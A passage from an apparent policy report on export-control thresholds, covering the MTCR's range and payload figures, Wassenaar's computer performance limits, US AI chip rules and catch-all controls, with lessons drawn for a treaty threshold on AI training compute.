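- their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, large motors, guidance sets and the re-entry vehicles that protect a warhead on its way down;
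- production facilities specially designed for any of these.

Space launchers are on the list because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. A smaller missile that contains a Category I part is also Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or duplicate that part. Without this rule, a seller could export a controlled motor inside an uncontrolled missile.

Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of Category I items, whatever their intended use, and approve them only in rare cases. Before approving one, the exporting government must obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government and take responsibility for ensuring that the item is used only for its stated purpose. Members don't authorise exports of Category I production facilities at all, since a country that buys a factory can become a supplier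 itself. But each government makes the final decision on its own exports.

### Where the two figures came from

The figures date from a working group that met at the US Department of Defense on 3 June 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the American think tank CSIS, reprints Richard Speier's account of the meeting. Speier also wrote a case study of the negotiations.

A staff member in a non-proliferation group at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload the countries of concern were likely to develop would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. Based on this, the working group set the payload figure at 500 kilograms, near the bottom of that range.

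The group based the range figure on Korea, the most compact region where it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Military planners there would want to keep their missiles well back from the border and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres.

The group also proposed an accuracy figure of 10 kilometres, meaning that half the missiles would land within that distance of the target. With a larger error, a 20-kiloton bomb would have done significantly less damage to a spread-out city. The entry for complete missiles has no accuracy figure, but the one for guidance sets still does. It covers sets accurate to within 3.33 per cent of the range, which is 10 kilometres for a missile with a range of 300 kilometres.

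The reasons for each figure are on record, so anyone can see what would make it wrong. For example, if a country learned to build a 300-kilogram warhead, the payload figure would be too high. An AI treaty should also record the reasons for its threshold, so that states revising the threshold can check whether those reasons still hold.

### What a missile could do

A missile can fly further with a lighter payload, so a seller could advertise whichever combination of range and payload falls outside the rule. The annex prevents this by covering what a missile is "capable of", even if nobody has configured it that way. Governments must also take the trade-off between payload and range into account.

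The definitions rule out other favourable assumptions. Range is the maximum distance with full fuel tanks, on the best trajectory and in still air. For drones it is the one-way distance, ignoring limits on the radio link. Payload includes items such as fuzes and removable mountings as well as the warhead, so a missile with a 460-kilogram warhead and 50 kilograms of these items has a payload of 510 kilograms.

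Suppose a missile has 2,000 kilograms of propellant, which leaves the engine at 2,300 metres per second, and weighs 1,200 kilograms without its propellant and payload. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, its final speed is:

v = 2,300 × ln(mass at launch / mass when the fuel runs out)

Its greatest range over flat ground is v²/g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

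| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass when the fuel runs out | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 3,500 kg | 1,500 kg | 387 km |
| 500 kg | 3,700 kg | 1,700 kg | 326 km |
| 800 kg | 4,000 kg | 2,000 kg | 259 km |

The missile can carry 800 kilograms for 259 kilometres, 500 kilograms for 326 kilometres, or 300 kilograms for 387 kilometres. A brochure that listed only the first combination would put it below the 300-kilometre range threshold, and one that listed only the last would put it below the 500-kilogram payload threshold. The missile is in Category I because the second combination meets both thresholds. A licensing officer needs to check only how far it flies with exactly 500 kilograms.

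In the early 1990s, the United States and China disagreed over how to judge a missile's range and payload. China's M-11 missile had a reported range of slightly under 300 kilometres with a payload of about 800 kilograms, so it would have flown further with 500 kilograms. The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan. In October 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability, as the United States did.

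MTCR (2017), a US government handbook for export officials, explains that a missile's inherent capability may differ a good deal from its maker's specifications. For instance, a launcher advertised for small satellites might be able to carry more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for capability tests, so that a developer could not pass by testing its model only at a weak setting.

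### Category II and intended use

Category II covers missiles and drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres but can't carry 500 kilograms that far. It also covers many materials and components with civilian uses, and some shorter-range drones that can spray aerosols. Members consider these exports case by case.

| Complete missile or drone | Category | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Carries 500 kg or more for 300 km or more | I | Strong presumption of denial |
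| Flies 300 km or more, but not with 500 kg | II | Case-by-case review |
| Cannot fly 300 km | Usually unlisted | National rules |

The original guidelines dealt only with nuclear weapons. In 1993 members extended them to chemical and biological weapons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)* (2021). The 500-kilogram figure was too high for these weapons, because a much smaller load of a nerve agent or a pathogen can kill many people. Lowering the figure, however, would have put many ordinary military missiles in Category I.

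The members added a rule based on intended use instead. According to NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, the presumption of denial now also applies to unmanned delivery systems "of any capability" if there is reason to believe that the buyer will use them for weapons of mass destruction. A missile that carries 100 kilograms for 150 kilometres is on no list, but a member should normally refuse to sell it to a government that wants it to deliver nerve gas. Like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, this rule covers cases that fall outside the listed limits, but it is harder to apply than the range and payload figures because officials have to judge the buyer's plans from whatever intelligence they have.

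### Missiles designed just below the line

Russia, a member of the regime, offers an export version of its Iskander ballistic missile, the Iskander-E, with an advertised range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, both slightly under the limits. The Russian army's version reportedly flies up to 500 kilometres.

The BrahMos cruise missile, which Russia and India developed together, had an official range of 290 kilometres, short enough to keep it out of Category II. Its warhead, at no more than about 300 kilograms, was also well below the payload figure. India joined the regime in 2016 and tested a longer-range version the following year, which suggests that the export rules influenced the earlier range figure more than engineering did.

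A buyer loses little by accepting a range of 280 kilometres instead of 300, and may be able to recover the difference. According to the MTCR handbook, an operator can increase range by carrying less payload, changing the amount of propellant or modifying the missile in other ways. The rule on inherent capability should cover a missile that exceeds the limits with a lighter load, but it is less clear about one that does so only after the buyer rebuilds part of it. The regime also has no inspectors to check whether an export version is physically different from the original.

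The range and payload limits have partly worked. If the Iskander-E can't reach much beyond 280 kilometres, its buyers have a considerably weaker missile than the Russian army does. According to CSIS, the limits became a kind of international norm that even countries that spread missiles vaguely acknowledged. A manufacturer that designs a missile to reach 280 kilometres is obeying the rule. The remaining danger comes mostly from how easily someone can upgrade the missile afterwards, and the same is true of an AI model trained just under a compute threshold.

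### How large drones came to be in Category I

The annex puts reconnaissance drones and cruise missiles in the same entry, because both are unmanned aircraft that could deliver a weapon. In the 1990s and 2000s, drones grew much larger and could fly for much longer. The MTCR handbook describes some that fly for 24 to 48 hours at about 20,000 metres and weigh up to 12,500 kilograms at take-off.

Almost any large drone meets the range figure, so only the payload figure decides its category. At 360 kilometres an hour, which is slow by the handbook's standards, a drone covers 300 kilometres in 50 minutes. Armed forces mostly use such drones for surveillance and for attacks with small guided weapons, but the presumption of denial applied to them as it did to nuclear-capable missiles. The regime exempts manned aircraft altogether, although they can carry far more.

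A big drone could still carry a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that experts have worried for at least 25 years that drones could help such weapons spread, partly because someone could convert a drone into a cruise missile. It adds that RAND reports in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk. The line had come to cover too many slow drones, although nobody could show that all of them were harmless.

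### Three American reinterpretations

The United States first tried to persuade the other members to change the rule. It circulated a paper in 2017 and formally proposed in March 2018 that slower drones be treated as Category II. Members decide by consensus, and they did not reach it in two years of talks.

On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply the change to American exports anyway, treating a Category I drone with a maximum airspeed below 800 kilometres an hour as if it were in Category II. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford 2020), by the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, explained the decision. Cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones would stay under the old presumption, and the United States would still refuse to export production facilities.

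Speed separates most drones from cruise missiles reasonably well. The handbook gives typical speeds of 360 to 640 kilometres an hour for drones, while cruise missiles usually fly at high subsonic speeds of up to 900. But speed is another proxy, and a designer could build a cruise missile that flies at 750. The 2018 proposal therefore included a definition of "cruise missile", which the annex lacks.

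In January 2025, during its last weeks, the Biden administration went beyond drones with a policy of "increased flexibility for case-by-case review" of some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers (quoted in Wilson and Swope, *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, 2025). The policy applied to "certain partners with strong export control systems", but the government did not publish a list of them.

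The policy also seems to have narrowed the ban on exporting production facilities. *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (United States Studies Centre, 2025) reports that the ban now appears to cover only complete facilities that can make a Category I system on their own. On that reading, the United States could help an ally build a factory that makes most of a missile but imports its engines.

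On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this would unlock a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 drones. The 2020 exception already covered the MQ-9 because it flies at less than 500 kilometres an hour. The newer policy goes further because it treats drones much like aircraft that the regime doesn't control.

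The annex stayed the same through all of these steps. A large drone is still a Category I item, and the United States changed only how it handles applications to export one.

### Are the reinterpretations justified?

Ford argued that governments had wrongly come to treat the presumption of denial as a ban, although the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting state. He held that a presumption can be overcome, just as courts presume a defendant innocent but convict him if the evidence is strong enough. Wilson and Swope likewise write that the United States had turned the presumption into a policy of denial, even for close allies with no programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

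Supporters also say that strict American rules did not stop drones from spreading. Turkey, Israel and China built and sold their own, and Chinese drones come without the conditions on use that the United States attaches, according to CSIS. Ford feared that a regime unable to adapt would eventually collapse.

Ford is right that the guidelines allow exceptions, but they also limit Category I exports to "rare occasions", and an exception for a whole class of aircraft is hard to call rare. Exempting a whole class also changes the presumption against export itself. The better argument for the 2020 policy is that the range and payload figures no longer reflected the danger posed by slow drones, and the other members would not agree to correct them.

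Critics of relaxing the rules for slow drones worry more about the precedent than about the drones themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that the change could legitimise later relaxing the rules for conventionally armed missiles. Armies increasingly use such missiles in ordinary warfare, so the argument that circumstances have changed applies to them too.

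His warning has partly come true. The regime as a whole has not made the decision he was concerned about, but the United States extended its flexibility to some missiles less than seven years later. Tom Karako of CSIS now argues for going further and replacing the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies. He thinks allies with strong conventional missiles will have less reason to want nuclear ones. He may be right, but this is a different argument from the one about slow surveillance drones, and his proposal would leave little of the original rule for those countries.

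Other governments can use the same reasoning. Russia is a member with the same right to interpret the guidelines for itself, and it could decide that its own partners deserve flexibility. China is not a member, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Press and expert reports named China as an exporter of Category I drones even before the 2020 US policy, but the United States has made such exports harder to object to.

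### What has followed

The United States Studies Centre credits the reforms with helping American exports, citing approvals of drones for India and Tomahawk cruise missiles for Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. The connection is weaker than these examples suggest, because the United States approved the Japanese and Australian Tomahawk sales in 2023, before the January 2025 policy, and the 2020 exception did not cover cruise missiles. The old presumption of denial evidently allowed sales to close allies when Washington wanted to make them.

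The 1987 figures remain in American regulations for civilian and dual-use drones. In January 2026 the Commerce Department let exporters send more long-range drones to allied countries without a licence. It kept the licence requirement for drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres (Barker, 2026, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports*). A further rule in August removed many controls on drones that fly for less than three hours, but kept the missile-related controls at 300 kilometres (Mondaq, *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs*).

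China revised its drone export controls in October 2026, effective 18 November. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the revisions tighten controls on some higher-risk items and simplify exports of products now common in civilian use. The government presented the changes as a response to changing technology and did not mention the American reinterpretations.

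The two figures have therefore stayed the same, but states no longer all reach the same decision when they apply them. An AI treaty could have the same problem if each state decided for itself when the ban on reserved activity applied. A government whose companies wanted to train a larger model could leave the threshold unchanged and announce that it would treat certain models as below it. The treaty would need to give the power to interpret the threshold to someone other than the state seeking the exception.

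## Drawing a line that technology keeps overtaking: computer performance

The missile regime has kept the same range and payload figures since 1987, but the Wassenaar Arrangement has raised its performance limit for computers at least ten times since 1998. It did so because machines that only governments could once afford repeatedly became ordinary office equipment. It also had to replace the unit it used to measure computer performance.

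Governments restrict exports of powerful computers because armies use them to design weapons, break codes and simulate nuclear explosions. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the early American limits. In 1984 the United States and Japan, then the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. American exporters needed a licence for any machine above 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1992, and above 1,500 million in 1994.

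### Composite theoretical performance

Wassenaar's first unit was composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter calculated it from the computer's design, so nobody had to run a test. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list of December 1998 sets out three steps:

1. Find how many operations each processor can complete in a second at each word length, which is the number of binary digits it handles in one operation.
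2. Multiply each rate by 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96), so that a 64-bit operation counts as one and a 16-bit operation as a half. Keep the highest result.
3. Add the processors together, counting the fastest in full and the others at a discount. Processors that share memory count for 75 per cent, and a machine with hundreds of loosely linked ones counts the last of them for 30 per cent or less.

The 1998 list covered any computer above 2,000 MTOPS.

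### Why the first unit failed

Ordinary processors began to handle short words in batches, mainly to play sound and video. Suppose a processor can complete either 1 billion 64-bit operations a second or 4 billion 16-bit ones. The 64-bit operations score 1,000 MTOPS and the 16-bit ones 2,000, and the formula uses the higher score. But weapons scientists mostly need 64-bit arithmetic, so for them the processor is no better than one that scores 1,000. Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) estimated that short words overstated a computer's scientific value by up to a factor of two.

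The formula also underrated vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and are well suited to large physical simulations. A special-order vector supercomputer could have the same rating as a collection of cheap processors that did the same work much more slowly. The limit therefore covered machines of little military value, and the formula rated the most valuable ones too low.

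Clusters were a bigger gap. Under a note in the 1998 list, exporters were not to add up the performance of computers connected by a local area network. A buyer could therefore connect a hundred machines, each below the limit, into a supercomputer that no licensing officer had reviewed. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already clustering less powerful American machines.

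By 2001 three American reviews, from Congress's audit office (the GAO), the Defense Science Board and CSIS, had recommended dropping MTOPS. CSIS argued that no single figure could measure a modern system. Supporters replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none. Replacing it was also difficult. Officials considered counting processors, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Formulas that included memory or connection speed needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

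### Adjusted peak performance

In December 2005 Wassenaar's members adopted a simpler unit, which the United States and Japan had proposed. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop here is a trillion operations a second. The formula is:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is the peak speed of each processor in teraflops. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security described 0.3 as a rough approximation of how other machines compared with vector ones across a range of applications.

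Suppose a server has 32 ordinary processors that share memory. Each completes 1,000 operations per clock cycle and runs at 2.5 billion cycles a second, giving it a speed of 2.5 teraflops. The server's APP is 32 × 2.5 × 0.3 = 24 WT. If the processors were vector processors of the same speed, the APP would be 32 × 2.5 × 0.9 = 72 WT. A limit of 70 WT would therefore cover the vector machine but not the ordinary one, although both have a raw speed of 80 teraflops.

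The new unit is easy to apply. AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its server processors, so an exporter can look them up. But APP didn't solve the problem of clusters, because it also leaves out machines connected by a local area network. The members had found a better way to rank single computers and accepted that they could not control clusters.

APP is also a poor measure of AI hardware. Developers train most models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, but the formula assigns a speed of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, even if it is the fastest in the world at training models.

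### Ten increases

| Date | Limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 list | 2,000 MTOPS | |
| By 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS | 3.3 times |
| December 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 4.3 times |
| By 2005 | 190,000 MTOPS | 6.8 times |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | New unit |
| 2009 | 1.5 WT | 2 times |
| 2011 | 3 WT | 2 times |
| 2013 | 8 WT | 2.7 times |
| 2014 | 12.5 WT | 1.6 times |
| 2015 | 16 WT | 1.3 times |
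| 2017 | 29 WT | 1.8 times |
| 2021 | 70 WT | 2.4 times |

The years given are when members agreed each change, and national lists follow later. For example, the European Union's 2020 list has the 29 WT agreed in 2017. The latest known value is 70 WT, which was still in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list in September 2025. Members updated their lists again that December, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

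Between December 1998 and December 2005 the limit rose 95-fold, or about 92 per cent a year, and doubled roughly every 13 months. Between 2005 and 2021 it rose 93-fold in the new unit, or about 33 per cent a year, and doubled every 29 months. The two series can't be joined exactly, because the change of unit also relaxed the rule. Every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was below 0.75 WT, and so were some faster ones.

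At the faster rate, a limit became obsolete within a few years. Most new desktop computers in 2004 had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the 1998 limit. The slower rate after 2005 is probably due partly to the change of unit, since APP excludes both clusters and the short-word arithmetic in which chips have improved fastest.

National law added delays. Before raising the level that applied to countries such as China, the American president had to send Congress a report justifying the change. The members agreed an increase in December 2009, but the report went to Congress only in February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The increase to 28,000 MTOPS took 15 months to reach American regulations. At the growth rate of those years, a limit that was right when members agreed it would have been less than half the right level by the time it took effect.

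The same number also appeared in too many places. When the unit changed in 2006, the United States had to amend about twenty provisions. Officials then found one they had overlooked each time the main limit rose, which still referred to computers of 500 MTOPS or less. An AI treaty should state its threshold once and have every other provision refer to it.

### Controllability

American officials justified these increases by arguing that governments could no longer control the slower computers. They seldom argued that faster ones had become less dangerous. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions* (2002) gave "rapid technological advances and controllability factors" as the reasons for the increase to 28,000 MTOPS. Roughly, a computer is controllable if few companies make it, buyers need the maker's help to run it,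 and buyers can't get or assemble a substitute elsewhere.

The choice of 0.75 WT followed the same reasoning. Officials looked at which computers the American defence and energy departments used for their own sensitive work, which is evidence of how dangerous such computers could be. They also looked at which machines the government could control, what countries such as China could already build, and whether the rule treated competing products equally. Chinese clusters made of off-the-shelf parts were by then among the world's 500 fastest computers, so a lower limit would not have kept that much computing power from China.

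By 2021 the reasons for raising the limit were almost entirely commercial. Manufacturers were selling 32-processor servers that came close to the limit of 29 WT, and servers with the next generation of chips would have exceeded it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), banks, hospitals, genetic researchers and fraud investigators wanted such machines for their databases. Members chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth. At the same meeting they stopped controlling technical data on four manufacturing processes because companies now used those processes to make products such as golf clubs.

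There is a good case for raising a limit in this way. If a weapons laboratory can buy an equivalent machine from a non-member or build one from parts sold in shops, refusing it a licence achieves nothing. Exporters lose sales, and officials spend time on applications that don't matter. By the 2005 fiscal year, the American limit already covered only a few rare machines. The Commerce Department approved 13 licences for computers that year, worth nearly $4.4 million, while the country exported about $46.5 billion worth of computers.

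Critics reply that commercial demand for a computer does not make it less useful to a weapons designer. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By December 1998, a machine twice as fast was below the Wassenaar limit. The GAO found that the Clinton administration had based its threshold increases on what was available and had not identified which security interests it wanted to protect at each level. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable".

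The critics are right about the danger, but an export licence cannot reduce it once the buyer has another source. Their better argument, which the GAO makes, is that unless officials define "controllable", nobody outside government can tell whether they raised the threshold because advances in technology made it necessary or because exporters lobbied for it.

A 1995 Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments recommended basing limits on militarily important applications while recognising that some technologies could not be controlled. Under this approach, a limit is useful only if it is above what anyone can easily obtain and below what some dangerous application needs. If ordinary computers become fast enough for that application, no performance limit will protect against it, and governments need another measure.

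For reserved AI, the two levels would move towards each other. The largest training run that inspectors might miss will grow as chips get cheaper, while algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Wassenaar's members could raise their limit and still keep the most powerful machines from their rivals. A treaty meant to stop everyone outside the consortium from building a dangerous model would have to lower its threshold as methods improved, even as enforcement became harder. The ban would be more necessary if many more people could build such a model, although by the controllability argument it should then be relaxed.

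### The American chip limits of 2022

The United States has gone through a similar cycle much faster with chips for AI. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 when their processing speed was multiplied by the bit length of their operations. The rule included connection speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

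Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it met both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which was just as fast at processing but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold them the H800, a version of its newer H100 with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek was still able to train a strong model, V3, on about 2,000 H800s.

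The chip rule was easy to avoid because it covered only products that met two conditions. A designer can escape a rule like that by changing whichever property is easier to give up. The missile regime also combines two figures, range and payload, but it tests what a missile could do if its operator traded payload for range. The chip rule had no such test, and buyers could partly make up for slow connections between chips with better software.

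### Total processing performance and performance density

The Commerce Department dropped the limit on connection speed in October 2023. It kept the processing figure under the name total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so the A100's score is still 4,992. The change put the A800 and H800 above the line, because Nvidia had not reduced their processing speed.

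A limit on TPP alone would have invited companies to sell several small chips in place of one large one. The department therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7. The 2023 rules put data-centre chips into two bands:

| Band | TPP | Performance density |
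|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for China | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence needed for China | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notify the government before shipping to China | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Notify the government before shipping to China | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The small chip in the example needs a licence, although its TPP is less than half of 4,800. A designer could lower its density by spreading the same circuits over a larger area, but fewer chips would then fit on each wafer, so each would cost more. That makes the density limit harder to avoid than the old limit on connection speed.

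The rules also restricted some harmless products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, had a TPP of about 5,300, which exceeded the 4,800 limit that applied to gaming chips as well as data-centre chips. Nvidia released a slightly slower version for Chinese players.

Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres in China, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just low enough to keep it out of the notification band. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H100 but could read its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a trained model, and the 2023 rules did not limit it. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* put pending exports of the H20 to Chinese companies at more than 1.3 million chips, worth over $16 billion.

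In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule. According to JD Supra (2025), it covered advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some closed AI models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. In April it had told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and in the summer it agreed to grant some licences.

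### The change of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains the rule that followed, in effect since 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory speed has thus finally become a control parameter. As with the American policy on large drones, the chips stayed on the control list and only the treatment of applications changed.

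Chips that go to China under this policy first have to enter the United States for laboratory tests, and a 25 per cent tariff applies to them on the way in. The tariff covers only two narrow ranges:

- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory speed between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200;
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a memory speed between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes a second, which fits AMD's MI325X.

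Ranges this narrow are much like entries that name a single chemical. Customs officers can apply them easily, but a slightly altered chip would fall outside both ranges.

These were the rules in April 2026. The US government had changed its policy on AI chips for China at least four times since October 2022, so a company could not safely assume that the rules would last the year. A chip takes longer than that to design, and Nvidia twice built products to fit a limit that the government then changed.

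Wassenaar could not have acted this quickly, because any member can block a change to its lists. SIPRI reports that Russian vetoes have led a growing number of states to adopt controls outside Wassenaar. The EU did so in September 2025 by adding advanced computing circuits and other items to its own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

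The American government allowed sales of the H200 because it decided they were worth having, not because it could no longer control the chip. Only a few companies can design such a chip and fewer still can manufacture it, so the government could have gone on refusing licences. An AI treaty could require anyone who proposes a higher threshold to state whether the work has become safer, the old threshold has become unenforceable, or the restriction costs too much. States could then demand evidence for that particular claim.

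## Covering what the list misses: end-use controls and "specially designed"

Every list of controlled goods leaves gaps. A chip just below the American limits can still go into a weapons laboratory's computer, and a missile plant needs thousands of unlisted pumps, valves and circuit boards. Export law covers these gaps in two ways. A catch-all control applies to unlisted goods because of who will use them or for what purpose. The phrase "specially designed" extends a list entry to parts and software made for the listed item. Neither needs a new control parameter, but both can make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it is breaking the law.

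### Iraq's purchases before 1991

Governments adopted catch-all controls largely because of what Iraq bought in the 1980s. It acquired machine tools, chemicals and metal parts from Western companies for its missile, chemical and nuclear programmes, and many of these goods were on no control list. In April 1990 British customs officers seized large steel tubes bound for Iraq. The paperwork described them as pipes for a petrochemical plant, but they were sections of a giant gun. British officials had earlier told the manufacturers they did not need export licences.

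In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. The United States already controlled unlisted goods for nuclear weapons work. Under new rules in 1991, exporters also needed a licence for unlisted goods if they knew the goods were for missiles or for chemical or biological weapons, or if the government told them so. The European Union adopted its own catch-all control in 1994.

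### What triggers the duty

In Article 4 of its current regulation on dual-use goods, the European Union (2021) covers unlisted goods intended for three uses:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- military purposes in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for weapons that somebody exported illegally.

The United States has separate rules for different end uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* covers computing. The table compares its triggers, as of February 2025, with the European ones.

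| What the exporter has | EU, Article 4 | US computing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the government | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Knowledge of the controlled use | Must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence | Needs a licence |
| Grounds for suspicion | Needs a licence only if national law requires one | No separate trigger, but ignoring warning signs can count as knowledge |

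Suppose a European company wants to export a vacuum pump that is below every listed limit. If the buyer's engineer mentions that the pump is for a missile that can carry nuclear warheads, the company must notify its government. If the buyer is a trading company that won't say where the pump is going, the exporter has grounds for suspicion, and whether it needs a licence depends on which member state it exports from. The previous EU regulation (European Union, 2009) also left that choice to national governments.

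American law defines "knowledge" broadly. The rules on military exports, reproduced in FindLaw's *Specially designed*, count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, and a court can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of facts. The Commerce Department's rules use the same idea. The European regulation does not define "aware", so its exporters have less guidance on how much they must ask.

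The American rule goes furthest for chip factories. If an exporter knows its equipment is going to a Chinese chip factory, it needs a licence for many kinds of electronics equipment even when it doesn't know whether the factory makes advanced chips, so it gains nothing by not asking. This is a useful model for an AI treaty, because a cloud provider can easily avoid learning what its customers are training.

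### Supercomputers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the supercomputer controls in October 2022, along with restrictions on AI chips. An exporter needs a licence to send even some lightly controlled chips and computers to China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer there. Officials presume denial for Chinese buyers but decide case by case if a foreign product outside American control would do the same job.

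The rule's threshold applies to the buyer's machine, not to the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers, or 200 with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of 400 equipment racks. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.

Because the definition counts the whole system's computing power, it covers the clusters that Wassenaar's computer limits leave out. If each chip performs 50 trillion 64-bit operations a second, 2,000 of them within the permitted 41,600 cubic feet make a supercomputer. But if the operator spread the same chips evenly over twice that volume, any block of the permitted size would hold only about half of them, and on a plain reading the system would fall outside the definition. The volume limit excludes ordinary networks of scattered computers,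 but it also gives a determined buyer a way to stay below the threshold.

To apply this definition, an exporter also has to learn a good deal about a customer's plans. A seller of 500 chips may not know that the buyer is getting another 1,500 from another supplier.

### AI training

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced the end of the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule and applied its catch-all controls to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that using advanced chips to train AI models could help China and other embargoed countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. The statement covered sales of chips to cloud companies, transfers of chips those companies already held, and Americans' help with training projects.

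According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a company should first find out whether the chips or services will train a model for a customer based in China or another embargoed country. If so, it must investigate that warning sign. It then has to decide whether it has knowledge, in the broad American sense, that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* adds that the statement put cloud companies on notice, which may make it easier for officials to argue that those companies knew of a violation.

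The statement set no minimum amount of training compute. As worded, a small model for designing nerve agents could require a licence, while a far larger model for office work might not. A compute threshold would reverse both results. A treaty drafter may want both rules, because a compute threshold alone would not cover the small weapons model, and the catch-all alone, like the general purpose criterion for chemicals, would not cover a peaceful company that loses control of a large model.

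The statement also warned that the United States could put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named buyers, for training a model that could support one of these uses, even if the company had not violated the rules. This lets officials act when they can't prove what a company knew, but it also leaves foreign companies unsure how to avoid being listed.

### "Specially designed" before 2013

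Export lists used the phrase "specially designed" for decades without defining it. Dyk (2004) notes in the appeals court opinion *United States of America v. Walter L. Lachman* that the phrase appeared more than 100 times in the 1988 control list.

The case concerned a hot isostatic press, a machine that uses high pressure to make materials denser, including some suitable for ballistic missiles. The American list covered presses with a chamber at least 5 inches across and any controls "specially designed" for them. In 1985 an American company, Fiber Materials, agreed to supply India with an 18-inch press. In January 1987 the parties changed the contract to a 4.9-inch press, just below the limit. On the same day the company's president signed a letter saying that the control panel would have extra capacity for a larger press.

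The company shipped the press and panel in 1988 without a licence. The small press had two heating zones, and the panel could control five. In 1991 the company's engineers connected the panel to a larger press from Switzerland.

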